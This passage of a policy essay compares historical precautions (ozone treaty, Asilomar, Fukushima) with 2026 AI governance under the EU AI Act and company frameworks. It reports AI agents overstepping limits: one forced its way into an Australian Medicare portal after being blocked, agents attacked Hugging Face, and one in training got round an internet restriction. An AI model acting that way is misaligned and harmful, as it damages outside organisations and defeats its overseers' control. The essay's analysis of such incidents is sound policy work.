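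Bostrom's main historical evidence is nuclear disarmament. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that a crisis or an accident could destroy them. Scrapping most of their weapons would have greatly reduced the danger and saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited cuts. States might have tried harder if the risk had been higher, but Bostrom thinks we can't rely on this, because a more dangerous technology might also give them stronger reasons to cheat.

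The evidence is less clear than he suggests. The world's nuclear arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads to about 12,000, although that is still enough for a catastrophe. Many governments also kept their weapons because they believed deterrence prevented wars. They disagreed about whether disarmament would make them safer, which is different from agreeing on a remedy and failing to adopt it. But the example shows that states can live for decades with a danger they all recognise.

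### Thirteen years to protect the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol is the best counterexample, because states waited until the damage was visible and still succeeded. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) explains that CFCs hardly react near the ground, but ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere breaks them apart, releasing chlorine atoms that can each destroy ozone repeatedly.

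The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. In March 1985 a group of countries signed a convention on protecting the ozone layer that set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning sharply every spring. The hole had already been growing for several years. Scientists call it a hole when ozone falls below 220 Dobson units. The lowest reading had dropped from 194 in 1979 to 154 in 1983.

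States adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, 13 years after the first warning and 28 months after the report from Antarctica. It required them only to halve CFC production by the end of the century. Later amendments brought a complete phase-out by 1996 in rich countries and by 2010 in poorer ones.

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated what would have happened if nobody had regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production had grown by 3 per cent a year. In the simulation, 17 per cent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065. Summer levels of sunburn-causing radiation in the northern mid-latitudes more than doubled. The simulation probably exaggerates what the Montreal Protocol achieved, since governments would surely have done something before two-thirds of the ozone had gone, but it gives a good idea of how much time they had to act.

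The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere (WMO, *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*). The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). In November, researchers estimated that the Antarctic hole would recover in the 2070s (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), about a century after Molina and Rowland's paper.

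One reason the ozone layer is recovering late is an exemption in the Montreal Protocol. States left out ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use up in making other products, because they assumed only about 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, conclude that emissions of these chemicals are delaying the recovery. Together with debris from spacecraft, the emissions could delay it by up to a decade, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026).

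The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weak evidence of the trend. The 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992 (WMO (2026)), but unusual weather made the 2026 hole the seventh largest in 48 years, according to CIRES's *NOAA, NASA rank 2026 ozone hole among 10 largest on record* (2026). The 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak level, reached around 2000.

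The world reacted late to ozone depletion and still avoided catastrophe, but it had several advantages that it would not have against a contagious pathogen. The damage built up gradually, so another year's delay made things somewhat worse but didn't destroy civilisation. The worst thinning appeared first over Antarctica, which has almost no inhabitants and where scientists happened to be measuring ozone. Sunlight also keeps making new ozone, so the layer repairs itself once the chlorine declines.

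Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, pointed out in his Nobel lecture that industry could have chosen compounds based on bromine instead of chlorine. Atom for atom, bromine is about 100 times as destructive to ozone. Had industry chosen it, he thought, the world would have had an ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to identify the cause. That would have been a negative interval in Bostrom's sense, and manufacturers avoided it by choosing chlorine without knowing how their choice would affect ozone.

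The treaty still depends on people noticing violations. Its Ozone Secretariat reports that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances. But when they met in Kigali in November 2026, they could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

### Voters reward relief more than preparation

Politicians also have to want to act early. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) tested whether American voters encourage them to, by comparing each county's federal disaster spending with its results in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The president's party won more votes where the government had spent more on disaster relief. Spending on preparedness, such as strengthening buildings before a storm, brought no detectable gain in votes.

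Healy and Malhotra also compared preparedness spending with the damage counties later suffered, and estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of damage. A president who wanted votes would still wait until after a flood to spend money.

This evidence is about storms and floods, which return often enough for voters to learn from them. Preparedness budgets were also much smaller than relief budgets, so a small reward from voters might be hard to detect. Voters may also have reason to be wary of preparedness spending, since they can see a relief cheque but can rarely tell whether money for preparation was well spent.

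Voters can reward a government for disaster relief for years. Michael Bechtel and Jens Hainmueller studied Germany after the Elbe flooded in August 2002, a few weeks before a national election. They found that the government's rapid aid raised the ruling party's vote by about 7 percentage points in the flooded areas, and that about a quarter of that gain lasted until the next election in 2005. After a catastrophe that nobody survives, there would be no voters to reward the government, so a government that responds to these incentives will neglect the dangers it can only deal with beforehand.

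### How quickly people reacted to the AI incidents of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents in 2026, most of them during tests, gave companies and governments a chance to react to a warning while the damage was still small. Among the cases documented in detail, news took longest to reach the victim after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government website. The agent was researching medical spending when it tried to get non-public data from a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the portal blocked the request, the agent found a way in. It read some internal files and created a small test file, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

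Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time. It was still 18 June in the United States when the agent broke in.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
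| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the flaw, tell Australia's cyber-intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office finds out | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister tells the public | 97 |

OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the breach, by reviewing old records, and another 29 to report it, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts" (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*). It sent the report to an inbox for tip-offs from the public. The Australian agency took five more days to take the portal offline. Until then, anyone else who found the same flaw could presumably have used it.

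Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's own systems never detected the intrusion and that the government is investigating why. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the intrusion might have stayed undiscovered if his company had not reported it by email. A government in that position cannot respond until the company responsible decides to tell it.

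Officials rated the impact as low, and the deputy prime minister called it "relatively minor" (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The low impact partly explains the lack of urgency. But nobody could know the impact was low until somebody investigated, and a more serious report would have arrived in the same inbox.

Hugging Face was much quicker, disclosing the July attack by OpenAI's agents three days after it ended. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations, said it had halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

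These responses took weeks, compared with years for the ozone treaty, but they didn't prevent another incident. On 20 September, 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. By 25 September the company had said it would stop all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. It promised to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, but the company itself will decide when that condition is met.

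The American government has mostly relied on investigation and voluntary promises. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a non-binding accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. The next day an official at the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that this investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it was probably not a response to that attack. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

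Australia set up a taskforce when it announced the breach, and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It is also considering a law that would require companies to report AI-related security incidents. OpenAI would welcome such a law, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Kwon told the hearing that the company had learned to warn people even when it has only partial information. OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations worldwide, and spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for other incidents.

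If OpenAI had reported the breach as soon as it recorded it, Australia could have fixed its portal about four weeks sooner. But faster reporting would produce more false alarms, because some incidents look serious until someone checks the facts.

### How common are false alarms?

Critics of regulation often list precautions they say were unnecessary. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner checked such claims for the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). They reviewed the scientific evidence on 88 alleged false alarms and judged that only four were clearly false alarms that had led to unnecessary regulation or action. In many of the others, the danger was real, scientists had not settled the question, or governments had never acted on the alarm.

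The four false alarms concerned swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and a disease of maize. After a soldier died of swine flu in 1976, American officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people in about ten weeks. The pandemic never came, but the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disorder that can lead to paralysis, for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

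The review shows that critics often call an alarm false without good evidence. But four out of 88 is not the rate at which precautions turn out to be mistaken, because Hansen and Tickner started with a list of alleged false alarms, not a list of precautions. They would have missed any mistaken ban that nobody complained about. They also had to leave many cases undecided, and a ban can keep a case undecided by ending the use that would have shown whether the product was safe. The count also doesn't measure how much harm false alarms do, and one serious false alarm could do more harm than dozens of minor ones.

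False alarms can also make people ignore real ones. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 and found more deaths in areas where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths. Tornado warnings are so frequent that residents can learn to distrust them. Warnings about existential threats are much rarer, but people might also come to distrust an AI safety institute that raises the alarm about every new model.

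### Restrictions that were easy to relax

In July 1974, a month after the ozone warning, a group of scientists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might spread cancer. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health issued detailed guidelines based on this approach in 1976.

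The institutes also tested the fear directly. In a high-security laboratory, researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected. Officials began relaxing the guidelines at the end of the decade, and by the early 1980s had exempted most recombinant DNA experiments. Laboratories have since done an enormous number of them without any known harm to the public.

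The rules slowed some researchers down. In 1978 a Harvard team that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to borrow a high-security laboratory at Porton Down in England, but failed. The biotechnology company Genentech succeeded first, partly because it built the gene from chemicals and so avoided the strictest rules. Patients began receiving its insulin in 1982, so any delay for them was probably short.

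If Asilomar was a mistake, it did not do much harm. Scientists had little evidence in 1974 that recombinant DNA experiments were safe. The rules they wrote were corrigible, in Collingridge's terms, because others could loosen them as evidence arrived.

### Deaths after the reactors closed

Japan's response to the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011 was far more expensive. Its other reactors closed over the following 14 months and, with brief exceptions, stayed closed until 2015. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by more than a third in some regions.

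*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (2019), by Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, compared Japanese regions where electricity prices rose by different amounts after the Fukushima accident. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The paper estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that contain 28 per cent of Japan's population. If the rest of the country was affected in the same way, the total would be about 4,500. By comparison, the Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, and local authorities attribute more than 2,000 to the evacuation and its aftermath.

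Germany also closed reactors because of Fukushima. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that this led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because coal-fired power stations ran more and polluted the air.

Neither estimate includes accidents that the closures may have prevented. But the two countries show that a government can respond late and still overreact. Both had ample warning and acted after a disaster, and the closures may still have killed more people than the danger would have.

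### The precautionary principle

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes his fullest case against the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). In its strong form, the principle requires governments to regulate anything that might harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and regulation is expensive. Sunstein objects that regulation might do harm too, so the strong principle, applied consistently, forbids both the activity and the regulation and can't be used to choose between them. Nuclear power is one of his standard examples, because closing reactors could mean more deaths from coal. Delaying a new drug could likewise kill patients who need it.

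He thinks the principle seems useful only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. Vivid accidents are easy to remember, and people tend to fear new technologies more than familiar ones. In Japan, everyone could picture a damaged reactor, but few would have connected an elderly neighbour's death in January with the price of electricity.

Defenders reply that few people hold the strong version. The 1992 Rio Declaration says only that governments should not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein accepts this weaker version, but it doesn't specify how much to spend or what evidence is enough. The philosopher Daniel Steel tries to repair the principle by requiring governments to judge the remedy by the same standard as the danger. If speculative evidence is enough to justify closing reactors, it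 is also enough to count against closing them, and the government should look for a remedy that meets the same standard.

Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, limits the principle to particular circumstances. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) he argues that it is reasonable to choose whichever option has the best worst case when

- nobody has reliable probabilities,
- the option gives up little that people care about,
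- the alternatives could end in something unacceptable, and
- the bad outcomes are realistic possibilities.

A ban on mirror bacteria fits these conditions fairly well, because chemists can make mirror drugs without them. Closing Japan's reactors doesn't fit them, because people gave up heating they needed to survive. The last condition is the weak point, because Gardiner has no exact test for which stories are realistic. But without that condition, any far-fetched story about an experiment ending the world would justify a ban.

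Sunstein himself later argued for special precautions against catastrophes, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. They still differ on how much to rely on numerical estimates when the probabilities are little more than guesses.

### When is a precaution worth its cost?

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives a simple rule. A government should act if

probability of the disaster × loss × share of the loss prevented > cost of acting

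The cost has to include any harm the measure does. The rule compares acting now with not acting at all, so it leaves out the option value of waiting for more evidence.

It also shows how many false alarms are tolerable. If a disaster would cost 100 times as much as a response that reliably prevents it, the response is worthwhile as long as more than one alarm in 100 is real. A government that follows the rule will then respond mostly to false alarms, and voters may not forgive it. If people grow tired of false alarms and half of them ignore the next one, the response might prevent only half the loss. It would then be worthwhile only if more than one alarm in 50 was real.

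Japan's reactor closures look poor by this rule. If they caused around 4,500 deaths by the end of 2014, they had to prevent roughly two more accidents as deadly as Fukushima in less than four years to offset those deaths. Japan had suffered one in about 45 years of commercial nuclear power. The risk of a much worse accident near Tokyo could change the result, but only if such an accident were very deadly or quite likely.

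In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same kind of reasoning to events that would kill at least 5 billion people. They start with Ord's estimates for the next 100 years of 10 per cent for a catastrophe from AI, 3 per cent for an engineered pandemic and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is about 17 per cent, or 1.85 per cent per decade if it stays constant. Five billion people are at least five-ninths of the world's population over the next decade, so an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe in that time, around ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

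American agencies already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The official figure is now somewhat above that.

Shulman and Thornley propose a set of measures, including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and research on AI safety. They expect these to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which is about 5 per cent of the total. With roughly 340 million Americans and $10 million for each life, the rule gives

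0.0185 × (340 million × 5/9 × $10 million) × 0.054 ≈ $1.9 trillion

This is nearly five times the cost, and it includes only the benefits to Americans alive today. If the measures achieved only about a fifth of the expected reduction, they would still break even.

The result is much weaker if the underlying risk is lower. If the measures always prevent the same share of that risk, their benefits exceed their cost only if the risk is above about 0.4 per cent per decade. At a tenth of Shulman and Thornley's estimate, the benefit would be about $190 billion, less than half the cost. The reduction of 0.1 percentage points is also their judgement, because nobody has measured how much a vaccine programme or an AI safety grant lowers the risk of a global catastrophe. Some of the cheaper measures could pass a cost-benefit test even if the whole package failed.

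If the rule counted everyone who might ever live, the loss would be so large that it would justify almost any sacrifice for a tiny reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments should not use this argument, because most voters would refuse to pay so much. In their view, governments should spend only as much as present voters are willing to pay on measures that mainly benefit the distant future, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild. Healy and Malhotra's results suggest a harder problem, because the voters they studied did not reward preparation even when it would have saved their own generation money.

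## How do current AI rules combine bans on known dangers with a search for new ones?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, combines targeted bans on a short list of practices with a policy-level requirement. Companies with the most capable general-purpose models must look for large-scale dangers and reduce them, including dangers the law doesn't name.

### The list of banned practices

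The original list, in Article 5 of the Act, had eight entries and took effect in February 2025. Among other things, it bans AI that manipulates people into seriously harming themselves or others, and "social scoring" (rating people on their behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated parts of life). Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* describes detailed exceptions. An employer may not use AI to infer that a worker is unhappy but may use it to detect that a driver is tired, because tiredness is a physical state. Police can seek permission to use live facial recognition to find a terrorist but not a shoplifter.

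None of these practices threatens humanity's survival, and neither do the two that the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the Act's bans. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also banned AI systems that produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent and systems that produce child sexual abuse material.

Almost any good image generator could make such pictures, so lawmakers still allow developers to build systems with that ability. A company breaks the law if it sells a system designed to produce this material, or if people can easily get its system to produce the material and the company hasn't taken reasonable precautions. A user breaks the law only by using a system for that purpose. Precautions count as reasonable if they match the state of the art and demonstrably work, so the standard can rise without a new law.

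This approach suits fake nudes, because the harm begins when someone makes or shares a picture. It would work much less well for a system that could break out of a laboratory, since that ability is dangerous even before anyone sells the product.

The Act requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to assess once a year whether the list needs changing and to report to Parliament and the Council, according to the European Commission's *Article 112*. The Commission can't add a ban itself, because that takes a new law. A Portuguese government notice, *The European Commission has published an annual report on its review* (2026), announced the first annual report in June 2026, 22 months after the Act entered into force.

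A scandal probably did more than the review to prompt the newest bans. "Nudification" apps had existed since at least 2019. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission opened an investigation into the social network X in January 2026, after sexually explicit manipulated images made with its Grok tool appeared there. Parliament and the Council adopted the new bans on 8 July, about a month after the Portuguese notice. The response was late, but quick compared with the ozone treaty.

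National authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the bans, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the bans' first day, the Commission used a separate law to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. The Commission's guidelines on the bans are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

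### Searching for dangers the law doesn't name

The Act's duties on general-purpose models are more relevant to existential threats. The strictest apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The company must test such a model, reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how to do this. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they are obeying the law. Meta refused to sign that summer, but the legal duties still apply to it.

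The code names four risks that every signatory has to assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Signatories also have to search for other risks. A company starts by listing ways its model could cause large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society, drawing on research and on incidents involving similar models. It then considers what its model can do and tends to do, decides which of the listed risks are systemic, and writes scenarios for how each of those could unfold. Some of its tests must be open-ended, to look for unexpected behaviour.

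The company also has to define levels of risk in advance, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and decide what safeguards each level requires. It may go ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

This is close to the cycle of listing, removing and searching described at the start, except that the company carries out most of it, looking for dangers in its own product and deciding which are acceptable. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter in which three policy organisations and several researchers complain that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The July 2026 amendments require the Commission to monitor whether the code is achieving its objectives, which is different from checking an individual company's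 tests.

If a company discovers a new kind of danger in a model, the Commission can act against that model, but Parliament and the Council must still approve any general ban before it is added to the list of banned practices.

The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter. A company has two days to send the AI Office a first report if its model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. A similar rule in Australia could have made OpenAI report the Medicare breach sooner, but it would not have helped the company notice the breach.

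### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. A panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. It can fine a company that breaks these rules up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

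A company with a turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million for being careless with a model that could help start a pandemic, but up to €1.4 billion for selling a banned nudification system. This is an odd ranking of the two dangers. The power to withdraw a model may matter more than either fine, because withdrawal would cut off the company's European sales.

The Commission first used these powers after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In late August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory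 Powers* to 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data.

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details. According to Uuk, it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

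These are good questions, but the Commission was still gathering facts nearly four months after gaining its powers. OpenAI had restarted its largest training run within days of the first requests.

The Act may not cover what happened. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies, and raised the question of whether the law covers models that escape from a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a product goes on the market. Lawyers cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) say the tests are therefore exempt.

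The Commission can reasonably reply that the exemption doesn't cover testing "in real world conditions", and the agents broke into real organisations. But the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose, which doesn't describe an accidental escape very well. A better argument might be that companies are supposed to manage systemic risk under the Act throughout a model's life, which begins with the main training run according to the Commission's guidelines. A court could accept either side's reading.

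The answer matters a great deal for loss of control, because an escape during testing can cause damage before there is any product to withdraw. If the lawyers are right, the Act's broadest safety duties begin too late for loss of control, one of the four dangers listed in the code.

### Rules that companies write for themselves

AI companies adopted their own if-then rules before the EU's rules applied. An if-then rule commits a company in advance to take a specific measure once it observes a specific capability or event. Anthropic published the first well-known set in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. These rules let a company continue development while its models are weak, without having to predict when they will become dangerous, provided its tests detect the change in time.

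OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous AI abilities into levels. In the April 2025 version, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. The Critical level for hacking includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High for hacking for the first time. On 7 August it said it couldn't rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed the Critical classification, and two days later it began releasing Astra to selected customers. The general version refuses advanced hacking requests, and only a small group of testers can use Astra's full abilities.

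The rule had some effect, since OpenAI restricted a valuable product. But the company chose the threshold, ran the tests, and decided when the safeguards were good enough. Under its original 2023 framework, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that was still rated Critical after safeguards. The 2025 version lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. After the Hugging Face attack, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite the rules again.

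Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, thinks a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She also suspected that some such warnings were marketing. OpenAI could answer that the version most people can use is not the dangerous one. This is a fair defence only if people cannot get round that version's refusals and nobody steals the model.

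OpenAI has also sometimes been more cautious than a published threshold clearly required. In late September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company was shelving the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

Anthropic's 2023 policy promised to pause training if the company couldn't make a more capable model safe. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a policy built around published safety plans and risk reports. The new policy dropped the promise, and the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

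The company argues that if careful developers stop and careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace. That could well be true, but under the new condition, two companies that are level would both continue even if each would prefer that both stop, because neither has a significant lead. A promise to pause also matters most when competition is fierce and the models are becoming dangerous, which is when this one lapsed.

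Anthropic did pause some of its riskier work in August, six months after it dropped the promise. A company's written policy is therefore a poor guide to what it will do, since the company may act more or less cautiously than the policy requires. A rival deciding whether to slow down, or a government deciding whether to legislate, can't rely on the policy because the company may change it just when following it becomes a disadvantage. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit avoids one form of this problem because the regulator never has a reason to abandon it, but a company that sets its own limit has a reason to abandon it whenever a competitor catches up.

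A law can make a company's promise harder to withdraw. Under the July 2026 amendments, if the AI Office opens proceedings over a product a company has built on its own model, the company can offer commitments, which the AI Office can make binding. If the company breaks them, the AI Office can reopen the case.

### Should rules apply to models or to uses?

Both the EU's systemic-risk rules and the companies' thresholds apply to models. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that models are usually the wrong target, and that governments should regulate what people do with AI and the effects it has.

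Current AI rules start from older, task-specific AI. Programs that assess job applicants, loans or tenants all help to make decisions about people, so the same rules on discrimination and explanation make sense for each. Inspectors can also test such programs fairly easily, because they know what each one is for and what a correct answer looks like.

A general-purpose model might write a children's story, draft a contract or fix a computer program, and each use carries different dangers. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size or the computing power used to train it, which Wang and colleagues think are poor guides to harm. Rules based on these properties cover many uses but address each only superficially. Tests have a similar problem, because a model's performance on a general reasoning exercise may reveal little about how it performs in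 a law firm.

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is easy to measure, but a company with better training methods might produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the largest models, arguing that smaller ones could be just as dangerous and that the bill ignored whether anyone would use a model in a risky setting.

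Regulating how AI is used works well when someone is using a system for a recognisable purpose, but it helps much less when the system does something nobody asked for. The people running OpenAI's hacking evaluation had not told their agents to attack Hugging Face, so a rule about permitted uses would hardly have applied until the break-in had happened. Use-based rules also do little to deter someone planning mass murder, who is already breaking the law.

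Wang and colleagues partly answer this last point by calling on regulators to look at the whole chain of events that leads to a harm and strengthen other barriers along it. For an engineered pathogen, the chain would include the company that makes the DNA, so supervising DNA synthesis would protect people no matter which AI model the attacker had consulted. This is a strong argument for policy-level measures outside AI, but it is weaker for loss of control, because an AI system acting on its own could do harm by many routes and a government would have to guard all of them.

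The EU already combines bans on known dangers with a search for new ones. Its list of banned practices mostly covers uses of AI. Its code of practice makes each company work out how its own model could do harm, instead of relying on the model's size alone, which partly answers the complaint that the rules are shallow.

### Calls for earlier or broader action

Some campaigners want governments to agree on limits before AI systems reach them. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. They left the exact lines to governments but suggested examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons and systems that can copy themselves without human approval.

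Like the proposed ban on mirror life, a ban on self-copying AI systems would rule out a hazard before it was in general use. It may already be too late for other bans to do this. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists proposed that no AI system should be able to carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. OpenAI's classification of Astra as Critical suggests that it has roughly that ability. Governments that adopted this rule now would have to decide whether to make a company withdraw a model, which is much harder than agreeing never to build one.

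The red-lines campaign will almost certainly miss its deadline. In late November the EU was still trying to revive talks on a global pact after failing to persuade President Trump. Uuk summarises an open letter calling for a more modest step, an international Technology Stability Board like the one Canada has proposed.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei proposed a different kind of limit in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on how fast they advance, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic immediately committed to having independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment.

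Only the second proposal addresses the problem of two companies with no lead. Each could slow down if it could see that the other was doing the same, and evaluators inside both might provide the evidence. Unlike a red line, a slower pace would also help against dangers that nobody has identified, but only if the companies and governments used the time to find and fix them. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission.

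Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI that could cause human extinction. They say experts disagree about how likely extinction is, but generally accept that the chance is above zero. The precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, forbids states to use that uncertainty as an excuse for delay. They add that the right to life requires states to protect people from threats as well as refrain from killing them.

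The second step is the most doubtful. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content, and in a 1998 dispute over hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal body declined to decide whether it was a general principle of international law. The first step is also weak, because almost any new technology has some chance, however small, of causing a disaster. The argument needs something like Gardiner's condition that the danger be realistic, though there is now a fair amount of evidence that AI meets it.

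Even if all three steps hold, a duty to regulate doesn't determine whether a state should ban, license or test something, and few courts could enforce it. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised that states have legal duties to prevent serious harm to the climate. This shows that such arguments can succeed, but the opinion was not binding and drew on decades of measurements.

Druzin and colleagues also claim that existing rules don't address AI as an existential threat. The EU's banned practices don't, and nothing in the Act mentions extinction. But the code requires companies to assess the risks that people will lose control of AI or get its help with biological weapons, which are among the main ways AI might cause extinction.

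### The United States and China

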